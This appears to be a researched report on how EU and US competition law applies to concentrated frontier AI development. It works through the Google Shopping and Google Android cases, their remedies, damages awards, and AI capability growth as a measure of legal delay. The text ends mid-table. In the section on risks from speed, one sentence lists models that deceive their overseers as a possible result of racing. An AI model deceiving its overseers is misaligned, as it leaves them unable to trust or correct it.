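# Competition law and the risks of concentrated frontier AI development

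## The tools of competition law and the risks of frontier AI

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits how companies can escape competition. It forbids rivals to agree not to compete, lets officials block takeovers, and restrains companies powerful enough to shut others out. The European Commission and national authorities enforce it in the European Union. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission share the work in the United States, where state attorneys general and private companies can also sue.

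American competition law goes back to the Sherman Act of 1890 and European competition law to the Treaty of Rome of 1957, so nobody drafted either with artificial intelligence in mind. Officials now apply these laws to AI because a few companies build the most capable systems and a few others supply what those companies need. It is unclear whether this makes AI safer. An order that opens a market takes power from a company that may have too much of it, but it may also bring more companies into a race that some competitors already consider too fast.

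### Who builds frontier models, and what they depend on

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Meta and xAI, which SpaceX bought earlier in the year, are somewhat behind. Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download and run, but these trail the leaders by some months. All of these developers need chips, data centres and a way to reach users, and some of these layers are much more concentrated than others.

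Concentration is highest in chips. Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the processors on which developers train and run models, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A top Nvidia accelerator costs about $30,000, and the company's profit margin has reached 75%, some 20 points above its closest competitor's. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing power at a little over 60%. The two figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design their own chips and keep many of them in-house, which adds to the world's computing power but hardly shows up in sales. In China, local makers such as Huawei now have more than half of the market, though Nvidia still dominates frontier training, as Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%,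 but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

Two companies in Nvidia's supply chain face even less competition than Nvidia does. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near monopoly on making advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has almost no rival in the lithography machines needed to make them.

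Cloud computing looks more open. Amazon had 26% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had lost three points in a year and Google had gained three. SpaceX, which includes xAI, entered the top ten for the first time with 3%, as did Anthropic with 2%. But these shares cover all kinds of business computing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, thanks to the chips it designs itself. It is also the only company with a leading position in every layer, since it has its own frontier models, its own cloud, and direct access to users through Android and Search.

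It is disputed whether the market for the models themselves is concentrated. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council at the White House, told an antitrust event in Washington in March 2026 that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and said that they overtake one another on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

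The overtaking is decent evidence of rivalry, but the count of five is weaker evidence than it sounds. American officials measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in per cent, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Their 2023 merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five companies of equal size score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and unequal shares would raise the score. Six equal companies would score 1,667, so the classification depends partly on whether "at least five" means more than five, and on whether one counts the Chinese developers. The cloud shares above come to roughly 1,360. Nvidia's 90% of accelerators contributes 8,100 on its own. None of these scores proves harm, since a market with few companies can still be fiercely competitive, but a count of five leading laboratories would not reassure an official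 reviewing a merger between two of them.

A count of today's companies also doesn't show how hard it would be for a sixth to join. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, as Epoch AI's Josh You reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Felstead cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that the market for foundation models has some features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, grants that the race looks competitive at first glance but lists regulators' concerns: the cost of entry, the cost to customers of switching suppliers, closed software, and a few platforms' control of distribution.

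Distribution is the hardest layer to measure because there are several ways to reach users. Apple and Google control the operating systems of almost all smartphones. Meta controls WhatsApp, and the Commission opened an investigation in 2025 into whether it was keeping rival AI assistants off the service. Developers find and share open models largely through one website, Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in 2026 for $12.93 billion. Digital Watch's *EU competition regulators expand scrutiny across the entire AI ecosystem* reported that Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, has said its officials are now examining the whole AI supply chain, including training data and energy.

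### Risks from power and risks from speed

Some of the dangers people associate with this market come from concentrated power. A company that controls an input can exclude those who need it. Gail Slater, who used to head the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, gives the example of a dominant cloud provider that favours its own AI products through pricing or better access to computing power. Customers who cannot switch suppliers become dependent and pay more. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, whom Bologa quotes, describe a "double harm": market power raises the price of AI and lowers the wages of the workers it displaces. Political influence is harder to document, but a government that runs its ministries on one company's models will hesitate to regulate that company. Reliance on one supplier also means that a single failure affects everybody. A long stoppage at TSMC,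 for example, would hold up Nvidia, Google and nearly every frontier developer.

Other dangers come from rivalry and speed. A developer that fears being second may release a model before it has finished testing it. According to Felstead, the possible consequences include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, theft of the model by hostile states, and models that deceive their overseers. Felstead calls this a race to the bottom. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but none wants to do so alone, and public promises of responsibility do not remove the commercial incentive to hurry. How much rivalry affects developers' caution is disputed.

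A remedy for one set of dangers can aggravate the other. If the Commission obliges a platform to admit rival AI assistants, users gain a choice and the platform loses some leverage, but the rivals gain a large new audience and a reason to reach it quickly. Conversely, an agreement among the leading developers to test for longer could make accidents less likely while entrenching their lead. People who say that competition policy is good or bad for AI safety are usually considering only one set of dangers.

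### The four tools

The first tool is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of limiting competition. Some agreements, such as price cartels, are so plainly harmful that the Commission does not have to prove any effect. A restrictive agreement is still lawful if it improves production or technical progress, passes a fair share of the benefit to consumers, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves real competition in place. A Commission regulation sets out how this exception applies to joint research, on the reasoning that companies with complementary skills are likely to make more progress together.

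Article 102 TFEU covers companies acting alone. It bans companies with great market power from abusing that dominance by shutting out rivals or exploiting customers. Dominance itself is legal, so the Commission has to define a market, show that the company dominates it (a lasting share above 50% is normally enough), and then show that a particular practice is an abuse. The company can contest each step, which is one reason these cases take so long.

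Merger control is the official review of takeovers and similar deals, which in the EU normally happens before they close. The Commission can forbid a deal that would significantly impede effective competition, or accept it on conditions. It has 25 working days for an initial review and usually 90 more for an in-depth investigation. The main weakness is the turnover threshold, which normally requires at least two of the companies to each sell more than €250 million a year in the EU. Hugging Face has annual revenue of about $150 million worldwide, so a $12.93 billion purchase of the company, which may be the main channel for open models, would ordinarily escape review in Brussels. National authorities with power over smaller deals can sometimes refer them to the Commission, as happened in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software allocates AI chips to tasks. Nvidia challenged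 the referral in court, and Bologa expects the judgment in December 2026.

Under the newest tool, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates companies as gatekeepers because they control an important platform service. Gatekeepers must follow fixed duties set in advance, whereas Article 102 requires proof of abuse in each case. The first six gatekeepers, designated in September 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The services listed in the 2022 text include search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not on the list, so the DMA affects a model developer mainly through some other service that the developer owns or needs.

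Articles 101 and 102 and merger control test the effect on competition, and the declared aims of the DMA are contestable and fair markets. None of the four was written to judge whether a product is safe. Safety can matter indirectly, since companies compete on quality as well as price, and a merger or cartel that makes products worse harms customers. But these tools would not let an official stop a company with many rivals from releasing a dangerous model. That task belongs to other laws. Felstead mentions the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks.

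### Remedies, and the course of an EU case

If the Commission finds an infringement of Article 101 or 102, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to end the infringement. The order often matters more than the fine, and it can include behavioural or structural remedies. A behavioural remedy requires the company to change its conduct, for instance by treating rivals equally, and someone must then monitor compliance. A structural remedy requires it to sell or separate part of its business. This needs less monitoring, but EU law allows it only where no behavioural remedy would be equally effective or where an equally effective one would burden the company more. The Commission can also close a case without finding an infringement by making the company's commitments legally binding.

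A typical case begins with a complaint from a rival, although the Commission can also start one on its own initiative. Officials send out questions and open formal proceedings if the answers seem to show a serious problem. The Commission then sends the company a statement of objections, which is a formal accusation, not a final decision. The company reads the file, replies in writing and can ask for a hearing. The Commission adopts a decision only after these steps, and the company then has a little over two months to challenge it before the General Court, which reviews both facts and law. A final appeal, on points of law only, goes to the Court of Justice. The decision stays in force during the appeals unless a judge suspends it.

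The Commission has no deadline for reaching a decision after a complaint. In urgent cases, it can impose interim measures, orders that bind a company during an investigation, if an infringement looks likely at first sight and waiting would cause serious and irreparable damage to competition. It has used this power very rarely.

### The American rules on agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, as Article 101 does in Europe. Section 2 covers monopolisation, and Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers mergers. Taken literally, Section 1 would outlaw most contracts, so courts have developed two main ways of applying it.

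Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal regardless of any benefits, which the defendants may not raise as a defense. Price fixing is the standard case, and courts usually treat agreements to divide up customers or cut output the same way. Under the rule of reason, which courts apply to most agreements, a judge or jury weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff first shows the harm, the defendants then offer a benefit, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

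The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason can decide a case, and the boundary between them is not completely firm. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a limit on televised college football games, which was on its face an agreement to cut output. It declined to apply the per se rule because sports teams must agree on some restraints to hold a contest at all, but the limit still failed under the rule of reason. AI developers who want to slow down together could hope for the same fuller inquiry, but they would have to justify the slowdown by its benefits to competition, and fewer accidents is not obviously such a benefit. They would also risk serious penalties, since the Justice Department can prosecute cartels as crimes and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

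### A yardstick for delay

When a competition case takes years, it matters how much AI changes in the meantime. One measure is the evaluation group METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by the time a skilled human would need, and the tasks are mostly software work. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

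The measure has known weaknesses. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples are not always equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty was close to regular, which is reassuring because the measure now has to cover systems working on tasks of many hours. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the human times underlying the estimates. Errors in these times could shift a given model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. One possible bias remains untested, since METR may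 have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Comparisons with the length of legal cases depend only on the doubling time, which is the more robust of the two numbers.

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. An in-depth EU merger review normally takes 115 working days, or about one and a half doublings. The DMA's target of twelve months for deciding whether a gatekeeper has broken its duties is more than three doublings. A seven-year investigation under Article 102 would span 23, but a forecast that far out isn't credible. The rate also doesn't describe the years in which the Commission pursued its older cases, when AI was advancing more slowly. For those cases, it shows roughly how far AI would advance during the same delay if the case began today.

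## Google Shopping: equal treatment in search results

Google Shopping (case AT.39740) is the leading European case on self-preferencing, in which the owner of a platform places its own services ahead of its rivals'. The Commission opened the case in November 2010, and the Court of Justice gave the final judgment in September 2024. The dispute concerned comparison shopping services, websites that collect offers from many online shops so that users can compare prices. Google ran one of these services as well as the search engine through which many people found the others. The case matters to AI developers because some of them reach their users through a search engine, phone or messaging app that a competitor owns.

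### From the complaints to the final judgment

Several companies complained to the Commission in February 2010 that Google was pushing their sites down in its search results, and the formal investigation began on 30 November. Google then tried three times to settle, according to Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026) in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*. In April 2013 it offered to label its own specialised results and show links to three rivals nearby. The Commission wanted more, so Google made another offer in October. In February 2014 it offered to display the three rivals in a format comparable to its own, although they would have to buy their places in an auction. The Commission accepted these terms but then asked for further concessions, and the settlement collapsed in September 2014. Three years later, Google used an auction to comply with the Commission's order.

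A new competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, took office that November. The Commission sent Google a statement of objections on 15 April 2015 and a supplementary one in 2016, with more data on how a website's position in the results affects its traffic. On 27 June 2017 it decided that Google had abused its dominance in search and fined it €2,424,495,000. The Commission based the fine on Google's revenue from its comparison service in 13 European countries, according to a copy of its fact sheet on Relayto. The General Court upheld nearly all of the decision on 10 November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 10 September 2024 (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024).

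The decision came 6 years and 7 months after the investigation opened, and the final judgment 13 years and 9 months after it opened. Google had to change its results page while the appeals were running, so rivals had some remedy during the second half of this period. But the Commission dated the start of the abuse to January 2008 in Germany and the United Kingdom, so rivals there waited almost ten years for the first change. Providers of rival AI assistants obtained an order concerning WhatsApp much faster.

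The US Federal Trade Commission began investigating the same conduct in 2011 and closed the file in January 2013 without acting on it, having found little merit in the complaints about self-preferencing. Part of a staff report that leaked in 2015 described a strategy of demoting certain specialist sites in commercially valuable categories, or not linking to them at all, but the agency stood by its settlement. Researchers have since used the United States as a comparison, because Google's results page there was not subject to the European order.

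### How Google favoured its own service

Google showed its own comparison service in what became the Shopping box, a block of product pictures and prices at or near the top of the results page. The algorithms that rank ordinary results did not apply to this box, but they did apply to rival services, which could appear only as ordinary blue links. One of these algorithms, called Panda, pushed down sites with little original content, such as comparison sites, which consist largely of other companies' offers.

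The Commission then had to show that a result's position affects how many clicks it gets. It relied on real users' behaviour, surveys and eye-tracking studies. On desktop computers, the first ten ordinary results receive about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on the second page receives about 1%. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page, according to the European Commission's press release on the decision, *Antitrust* (2017).

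According to the Commission's figures, as summarised by the search analytics company Pi Datametrics, visits to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 19-fold in France between 2008 and 2017. Certain rival sites suddenly lost 85%, 92% and 80% of their traffic in the same three countries. The increases are weaker evidence than the falls, because Google's service started small and online shopping was growing anyway, but the falls do not measure the decline of the whole sector. Idealo, the largest German comparison site, did not follow the general downward trend, and Google's Panda algorithm never applied to it. Its later claim for damages therefore rested mainly on the visitors the Shopping box had drawn away.

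Google argued that comparison sites also compete with marketplaces such as Amazon, which would make its own position look weaker. The Commission treated comparison services as a separate market, but added that Google had distorted competition significantly even with marketplaces included.

Google's main defence in court was that the Commission was really accusing it of refusing access to its results page. Under the Court of Justice's 1998 *Bronner* judgment, such a refusal is an abuse only if rivals cannot do without the access, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition, and there is no objective justification. As Jeromin explains in *Google Shopping v. Idealo*, the court rejected Google's argument because the rivals were already on the page, and Google's fault was to treat them worse there.

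According to Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping*, the court held that self-preferencing is not unlawful "as a general rule" but that Google's conduct was discriminatory. An AI developer who complains that a platform favours its owner's assistant would therefore have to show that the owner is dominant and that the particular treatment is discriminatory and harms competition.

### An order to treat rivals equally

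The Commission gave Google 90 days to treat rival comparison services no less favourably than its own, and let it choose the technical means. The remedy was behavioural, so Google kept both its search engine and its comparison service.

On 27 September 2017 Google announced its solution, which Lengow's *Google Shopping changes* (2017) described a few days later. Google separated its comparison website from the Shopping box and ran the website as a distinct business, Google Shopping Europe. Any comparison service could now bid for places in the box, and Google Shopping Europe would have to bid in the same way.

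Suppose a shoe shop wants to appear there. It can give its product list to a comparison service such as Kelkoo, which uploads the list to Google and bids a price per click. When someone searches for sandals, Google's software matches the search with the uploaded offers and selects the winners. The user sees a picture, a price and the name of the shop, with a line such as "By Kelkoo" underneath. Clicking the picture leads straight to the shop's website. Kelkoo pays Google for the click, the shop pays Kelkoo, and Kelkoo keeps the difference.

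Rivals objected that this turned them into Google's advertising agents. The lawyer Thomas Hoppner, who has worked for Google's rivals, made this case in *Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision* (2020). Users still compare products inside Google's box, Google's software still chooses the results, and only Google learns from the clicks. When Kelkoo pays Google 50 cents in the auction, it loses that money, but when Google Shopping Europe pays the same sum, the money stays within the group. Google also told the General Court that it had not changed the algorithms that demote rival sites in the ordinary results.

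Google argued that the order required only equal access to the Shopping box, and its advisers said that the auction does not distinguish between bidders. Hoppner pointed out that the decision refers to equal treatment on the general results pages, of which the box is only one part. Hoppner seems to have the better argument on the wording, but the Commission left enough room for Google to base its remedy on the narrower reading.

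### What changed for comparison services

Both sides can cite true figures because they count different clicks. According to a Commission official whom Hoppner cites, Google reported in 2020 that under the remedy, 47% of clicks in the Shopping box went to advertisements that rivals had placed. But fewer than 1% of clicks in the box led to the website of any comparison service, and fewer than 0.5% led to a rival's.

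Many of the new bidders were also not ordinary comparison sites. In autumn 2018, the marketing software company Searchmetrics examined about 500,000 search terms in each of the United Kingdom, France and Germany. SocPub's *Searchmetrics Google Shopping Study Reveals “Fake” Competition for Ads* reported that few classic comparison sites appeared in the box. Hoppner attributes this to discounts that Google offered to merchants who used other services, which gave advertising agencies a reason to set up a simple comparison page and start bidding.

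Hoppner also collected traffic and revenue data from 25 comparison services in 21 countries. Between June 2017 and June 2020, visits to these services from Google's ordinary results did not increase, although online shopping was growing, and desktop visits fell by 1.5%. The profit from this traffic fell by 51.4%. Clicks on advertisements in the Shopping box earned less than half as much as clicks from ordinary results, and their profitability fell by 46.5% as auction prices rose. The services that supplied the data had an interest in the outcome, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to Google rather than to marketplaces or changing habits. Still, the services earned less from Google's traffic after the remedy than before it, which is hard to reconcile with success.

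Hyman and colleagues did have a comparison group, the United States. They searched for 60 branded products four times each in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which produced 960 results pages. A Shopping box or similar advertising block appeared on 19% of the European pages. In 76% of these cases it held offers from both Google and rivals, and Google had 49% of the places in those mixed blocks. In the United States Google had all the places, so the order clearly changed the results page.

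Hyman and colleagues separately used an online simulation to test where people click. A box with pictures and prices attracted 23.1% of clicks when it carried the Google Shopping label and 21.1% when it carried the name of an invented service, Netcompare. Plain links in its place drew less than 4% each. When Google and Kelkoo each had half of an illustrated box, Kelkoo received 10.1% of clicks when its half was on the right and 15.7% when it was on the left. People responded to pictures and position and mostly ignored the name, so a line reading "By Kelkoo" under a picture in Google's box was unlikely to bring Kelkoo many visitors, though a separate box for Kelkoo might have done so.

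These results are based on first clicks in a simulation, and the paper is still a draft. FairSearch, a lobby group founded by Google's competitors, paid for part of the work, but the conclusions are not favorable to its cause. Hyman and colleagues doubt whether the gains were large enough to justify the years of litigation, and they know of no evidence that competition authorities test their remedies in advance or routinely measure them afterwards.

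Google calls the remedy a success. In *Supporting a dynamic online shopping industry in Europe*, Google's Lauren McSherry writes that more than 700 groups of comparison services now place advertisements in the box and win billions of clicks, and that European merchants made about 1.5 billion sales through these advertisements in 2024. McSherry argues that the Commission would have taken action if the system did not work. The sales figure shows that the box is useful to shops, but it is weak evidence that the box helps comparison services, which need visitors or a decent margin. The 700 groups may also include many of the agencies that Searchmetrics and Hoppner describe. No one appears to have published figures for how many independent comparison sites closed or how many would have survived without the abuse.

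Turkey's competition authority also ruled against Google over shopping results and rejected the European auction as a solution. When talks about a remedy stalled, Google removed the Shopping box from its Turkish results page, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Google removes display of its shopping unit in Turkey*. That ended the discrimination, but it also removed a feature that many people used.

### The Commission's second attempt

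The legal scholar Florian Heimann titled a commentary on the 2024 judgment *The End of the Google Shopping Saga* (2024), but the Commission had already opened a new case. Article 6(5) of the DMA forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than other companies' similar services.

Google had to comply from 7 March 2024. It removed its flight search unit from European results pages and added a tab and a new block that lead to comparison sites. The Commission opened proceedings on 25 March 2024. In its compliance report of 6 March 2025, Google maintained that its March 2024 measures were sufficient and confirmed that it had not changed them. The Commission disagreed in its preliminary findings of 19 March 2025, and on 23 July 2026 it decided that Google was still breaking the rule. According to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), Google favours its own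 services for shopping, flights, trains, accommodation, local places, translation, sports results and games.

A second decision on the same day concerned Google's app store, and the fines for both totalled €890 million, as Euronews reported in *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). The Commission also ordered Google to end the infringement, explain how it will comply, and pay periodic penalties if it does not. As in 2017, Google will make the first proposal for a new results page.

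The proceedings lasted 28 months, compared with 79 for the investigation in the Shopping case. So fixed duties saved time, but the Commission still took more than twice the DMA's twelve-month target. At METR's current rate, the time horizon of AI systems would double almost eight times in 28 months, a more than 200-fold increase.

### Damages

Companies harmed by an abuse can sue in national courts, which must accept the Commission's finding once it is final. Google's rivals therefore had to prove only their losses for the years up to June 2017. For later years, they also had to prove that the abuse had continued, so the courts had to judge Google's remedy.

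In a case that Idealo had begun in 2019, a Berlin court found on 13 November 2025 that users still took the Shopping box for Google's own service and that only a small minority clicked through to a rival. In its view, the abuse lasted until at least the end of 2023, after which the DMA applied. A Paris court reached a similar conclusion eleven days later. It awarded the comparison site Twenga €51.5 million and thought it plausible that the harm had continued through 2022, as Jeromin reports.

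Losses are hard to calculate because nobody knows how the market would have developed without the abuse. The Berlin court rejected both Idealo's and Google's models. It took Idealo's traffic in the year before the abuse, 38.3 million visits, and assumed that it would have grown at the same rate as German online shopping. This simple method could give an estimate that is too low or too high, since comparison sites might have grown faster than online shopping in its early years, or lost ground to Amazon even without the abuse. The court awarded Idealo about 14% of its claim.

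Google said it was pleased the court had dismissed most of these "exorbitant claims", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Ordered to Pay €573 Million in German Shopping Suits* (2025). The largest award came on 1 July 2026, when a Stockholm court ruled for PriceRunner, owned by the payments company Klarna (Euronews, *Google ordered to pay Klarna €1.7 billion over search abuse*, 2026). The presiding judge called it the largest sum ever awarded in a Swedish competition case, according to B.T.'s *Google skal betale milliarderstatning til svenske Pricerunner* (2026).

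| Claimant | Court and date | Claim | Award with interest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealo | Berlin, November 2025 | €3.3 billion | €465 million | Bloomberg Law |
| Producto | Berlin, November 2025 | €290 million | €107 million | Bloomberg Law |
| PriceRunner | Stockholm, July 2026 | 77 billion kronor | 14.3 billion kronor plus interest, about €1.7 billion | Euronews, B.T. |

Together with Twenga's, these awards come to about €2.3 billion, almost as much as the fine. Google may not have to pay that amount, because its disputes with Idealo, Producto and PriceRunner are still on appeal. PriceRunner is seeking more, saying that its award covers only 22% of its loss, and also claims damages for the period after 2023, according to Gräsberg (2026) in *Pricerunner*.

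Other pending claims include one for €2.97 billion from Moltiply, which owns the Italian comparison site Trovaprezzi, and one for billions of pounds from Kelkoo. Mukherjee and Foo reported in *Google rivals line up seeking damages after record $1 billion EU fine* that private claims against Google in Europe could reach $10 billion, although that estimate draws on lawyers and litigation financiers who profit from such suits. Google says that the claims have no merit and that the claimants want a payout instead of investing in their own products. Klarna's lawyer expects the Swedish appeal to take more than a year, and probably several. In July 2026 Google said that it had settled on confidential terms with Foundem, a British comparison site that was among the first to complain to the Commission.

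## Google Android: defaults and choice screens

Google Android (case AT.40099) dealt with how people came to use Google on their phones, whereas the Shopping case dealt with what they saw after searching. Google owns Android, which ran on about 80% of smartphones in Europe when the Commission decided the case. Anyone can use Android's basic code, but phone makers need a licence for Google's own apps, and the Commission objected to the conditions of that licence. AI developers now want the same default placement on phones, so the measured effects of this case are evidence of how valuable a default is and how far an order can undo that advantage.

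### Eleven years to a final judgment

The lobby group FairSearch complained to the Commission in March 2013. The Commission opened proceedings on 15 April 2015 and decided on 18 July 2018 that Google had abused its dominance. The Commission fined Google €4,342,865,000 and gave it 90 days to stop. The investigation took 39 months, about half as long as the Shopping investigation.

The appeals took much longer. On 14 September 2022 the General Court upheld most of the decision but annulled the part on exclusive payments and cut the fine by 5% to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and the Court of Justice dismissed that appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). Google had to obey most of the order throughout, so the delay mattered less to phone makers than to companies that wanted to know what the law was.

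### Three restraints

The first restraint was tying, which means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store, Google's app store, had to preinstall the Google Search app and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. Manufacturers told the European Commission that the Play Store was essential because buyers expect it and cannot lawfully download it themselves.

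Google also shared advertising revenue with some large manufacturers and mobile networks, on condition that they preinstalled no rival search engine on any phone in an agreed range. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10 million phones and Google pays it €2 for each. A rival that wants to be preinstalled on only 1 million of them has to compensate the manufacturer for the whole €20 million, or €20 per phone. The Commission concluded that no rival could pay that and still make a profit.

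The third restraint concerned forks, which are versions of Android that other companies build from the published code. A manufacturer that sold even one phone with a fork Google had not approved lost the right to preinstall Google's apps on any of its phones. According to the Commission, this stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork.

The General Court annulled the finding on revenue sharing because the Commission had not proved that the payments were abusive, but it still counted them as part of the background. Google had replaced agreements covering a whole range of devices with agreements covering single devices, and between 2011 and 2016 the two kinds together applied to more than half of the Android devices sold in the European Economic Area (EEA). On those devices, manufacturers were free to install a rival next to Google only in theory. The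 Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this reasoning in *Judgment of the Court* (2026). A lawful contract can therefore help to show that another contract is abusive, which matters wherever a platform combines several deals with the same manufacturer.

### How a default keeps its users

Status quo bias is economists' term for the tendency to stay with whatever is already in place. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, defines the effect of a default as the probability that a person ends up with an option when it is preset, minus the probability that the same person would pick it if nothing were preset. If changing a default takes almost no effort and people know what they want, the difference should be close to zero.

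The Commission illustrated the effect of defaults mainly by comparing Android and Windows phones. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google. On Windows phones, where Microsoft's Bing was preinstalled and users had to download Google's app, the figure was below 25%. People who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 70 points.

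Google replied that downloading a rival app is easy and free, and that users stay because its products are better. The Court of Justice did not rule out quality as a factor, but held that once the Commission has shown that preinstallation distorted users' choices, quality cannot simply be assumed to explain them. It found that Google had not offered sufficient proof. It also held that the Commission does not always have to work out what the market would have looked like without the conduct, or show that the conduct could exclude a rival as efficient as Google. In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, the competition lawyers Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) expect this to make abuse easier to prove. If they are right, a complaint about a preinstalled AI assistant would be easier to win than the Android case was.

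### From separate licences to the choice screen

Google changed its contracts in October 2018. Its Android chief, Lockheimer (2018), announced in *Complying with the EC's Android decision* that manufacturers could now build forks for the EEA and license the Play Store without Search or Chrome. But they had to pay for the Play Store and the other apps, which had been free. Google also offered separate commercial agreements to manufacturers that still preinstalled Search and Chrome, so most had little reason to leave them out.

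The Commission wanted further changes, and Google began asking users directly which apps they wanted. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2023) describes how it did this in two stages. In April 2019 Google began showing a list of additional search engines and browsers to people who opened the Play Store after an update. From March 2020, everyone who set up a new Android phone in the EEA had to choose a search engine from a list of four. The phone then installed the chosen engine's app and made that engine the default in Chrome and in the home screen search box. This was the first screen that required users to choose, and it came about 20 months after the Commission's decision. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, the time horizon of AI systems would grow more than fortyfold in 20 months.

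Google always had one of the four places on the choice screen and auctioned the other three every quarter in each country. The three highest bidders appeared, and each paid Google the fourth-highest bid whenever a user picked it. *Choice Screen Auctions* (Ostrovsky, 2020) showed that charging per installation rather than per appearance had a large effect on who won. Suppose one search engine earns €10 from each new user and 1 user in 100 would choose it, while another earns €4 and 10 in 100 would choose it. In an auction per installation, the first can bid up to €10 and the second only €4, so the first wins. In an auction per appearance, a place is worth 10 cents to the first and 40 cents to the second, so the second wins. Google's design therefore favoured companies that earned a lot from each user, and engines with strict privacy rules tended to lose.

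Five rivals, including DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, complained in an open letter in October 2020. The Commission told reporters that it then discussed improvements with Google, according to Engadget's *Google will let rivals appear as default search engine options on Android*. From September 2021, places on the choice screen were free and the screen listed up to twelve search engines, with the five most popular in each country at the top in random order. According to Google's *About the choice screen* (2023), a user sees the screen only once per device, during setup. DuckDuckGo counted more than 15 presses to change the default everywhere by hand afterwards, according to Search Engine Land's *Google drops the auction from its search choice screen*.

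### What happened to market shares

Google's share of mobile search in the EU barely changed. It averaged more than 96% between 2017 and 2022, according to the StatCounter web analytics data that Vasquez Duque uses. It fell by about one percentage point around 2021, but Google's share fell as much in rich countries without a choice screen. The published version of the study by Decarolis and colleagues (2025) estimates the causal effect of the European changes at less than one percentage point.

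Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the interventions in Russia and Turkey each cut Google's search share by more than ten points. In 2017, Russia's competition authority made Google end its exclusive contracts and show a choice screen on both new phones and those already in use. The screen had only three options, and one of them was Yandex, a strong local search engine. Turkey's authority used no choice screen but forced Google to let manufacturers negotiate freely over the default. Huawei, an important brand there, then switched its phones to Yandex, which was also well known in Turkey. Manufacturers in the EEA had also gained some freedom in 2018, but Google still offered them commercial agreements for preinstalling Search, and few countries there had a strong local search engine. Decarolis and colleagues conclude that a choice screen hardly affects competition unless some rival can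 match Google's quality or is willing to invest in the local market.

Choice screens predate the Android case. Microsoft had tied its Internet Explorer browser to Windows, and in December 2009 it avoided a fine by committing to show European users a list of browsers for five years, a commitment the Commission made binding. But an update of Windows 7 left out the screen, and about 15 million users did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. The Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance and did not notice the omission for more than a year. In March 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million, the first time it had fined a company for breaking such a commitment.

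In 2019 the Commission still cited the browser choice screen as an example of an effective remedy. Vasquez Duque later compared the EU with other high-income countries and found that the screen had reduced Internet Explorer's share by only about two percentage points in its first year. People were switching from Internet Explorer to Firefox and Chrome almost everywhere, including in countries without the screen.

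In March 2024, the DMA extended the choice-screen duty to Apple and to browsers on Android. Vasquez Duque estimated the law's effect with a statistical method that uses historical data from many countries to predict what would have happened in the EU without it.

| Measure | Product | Change in market share | Source |
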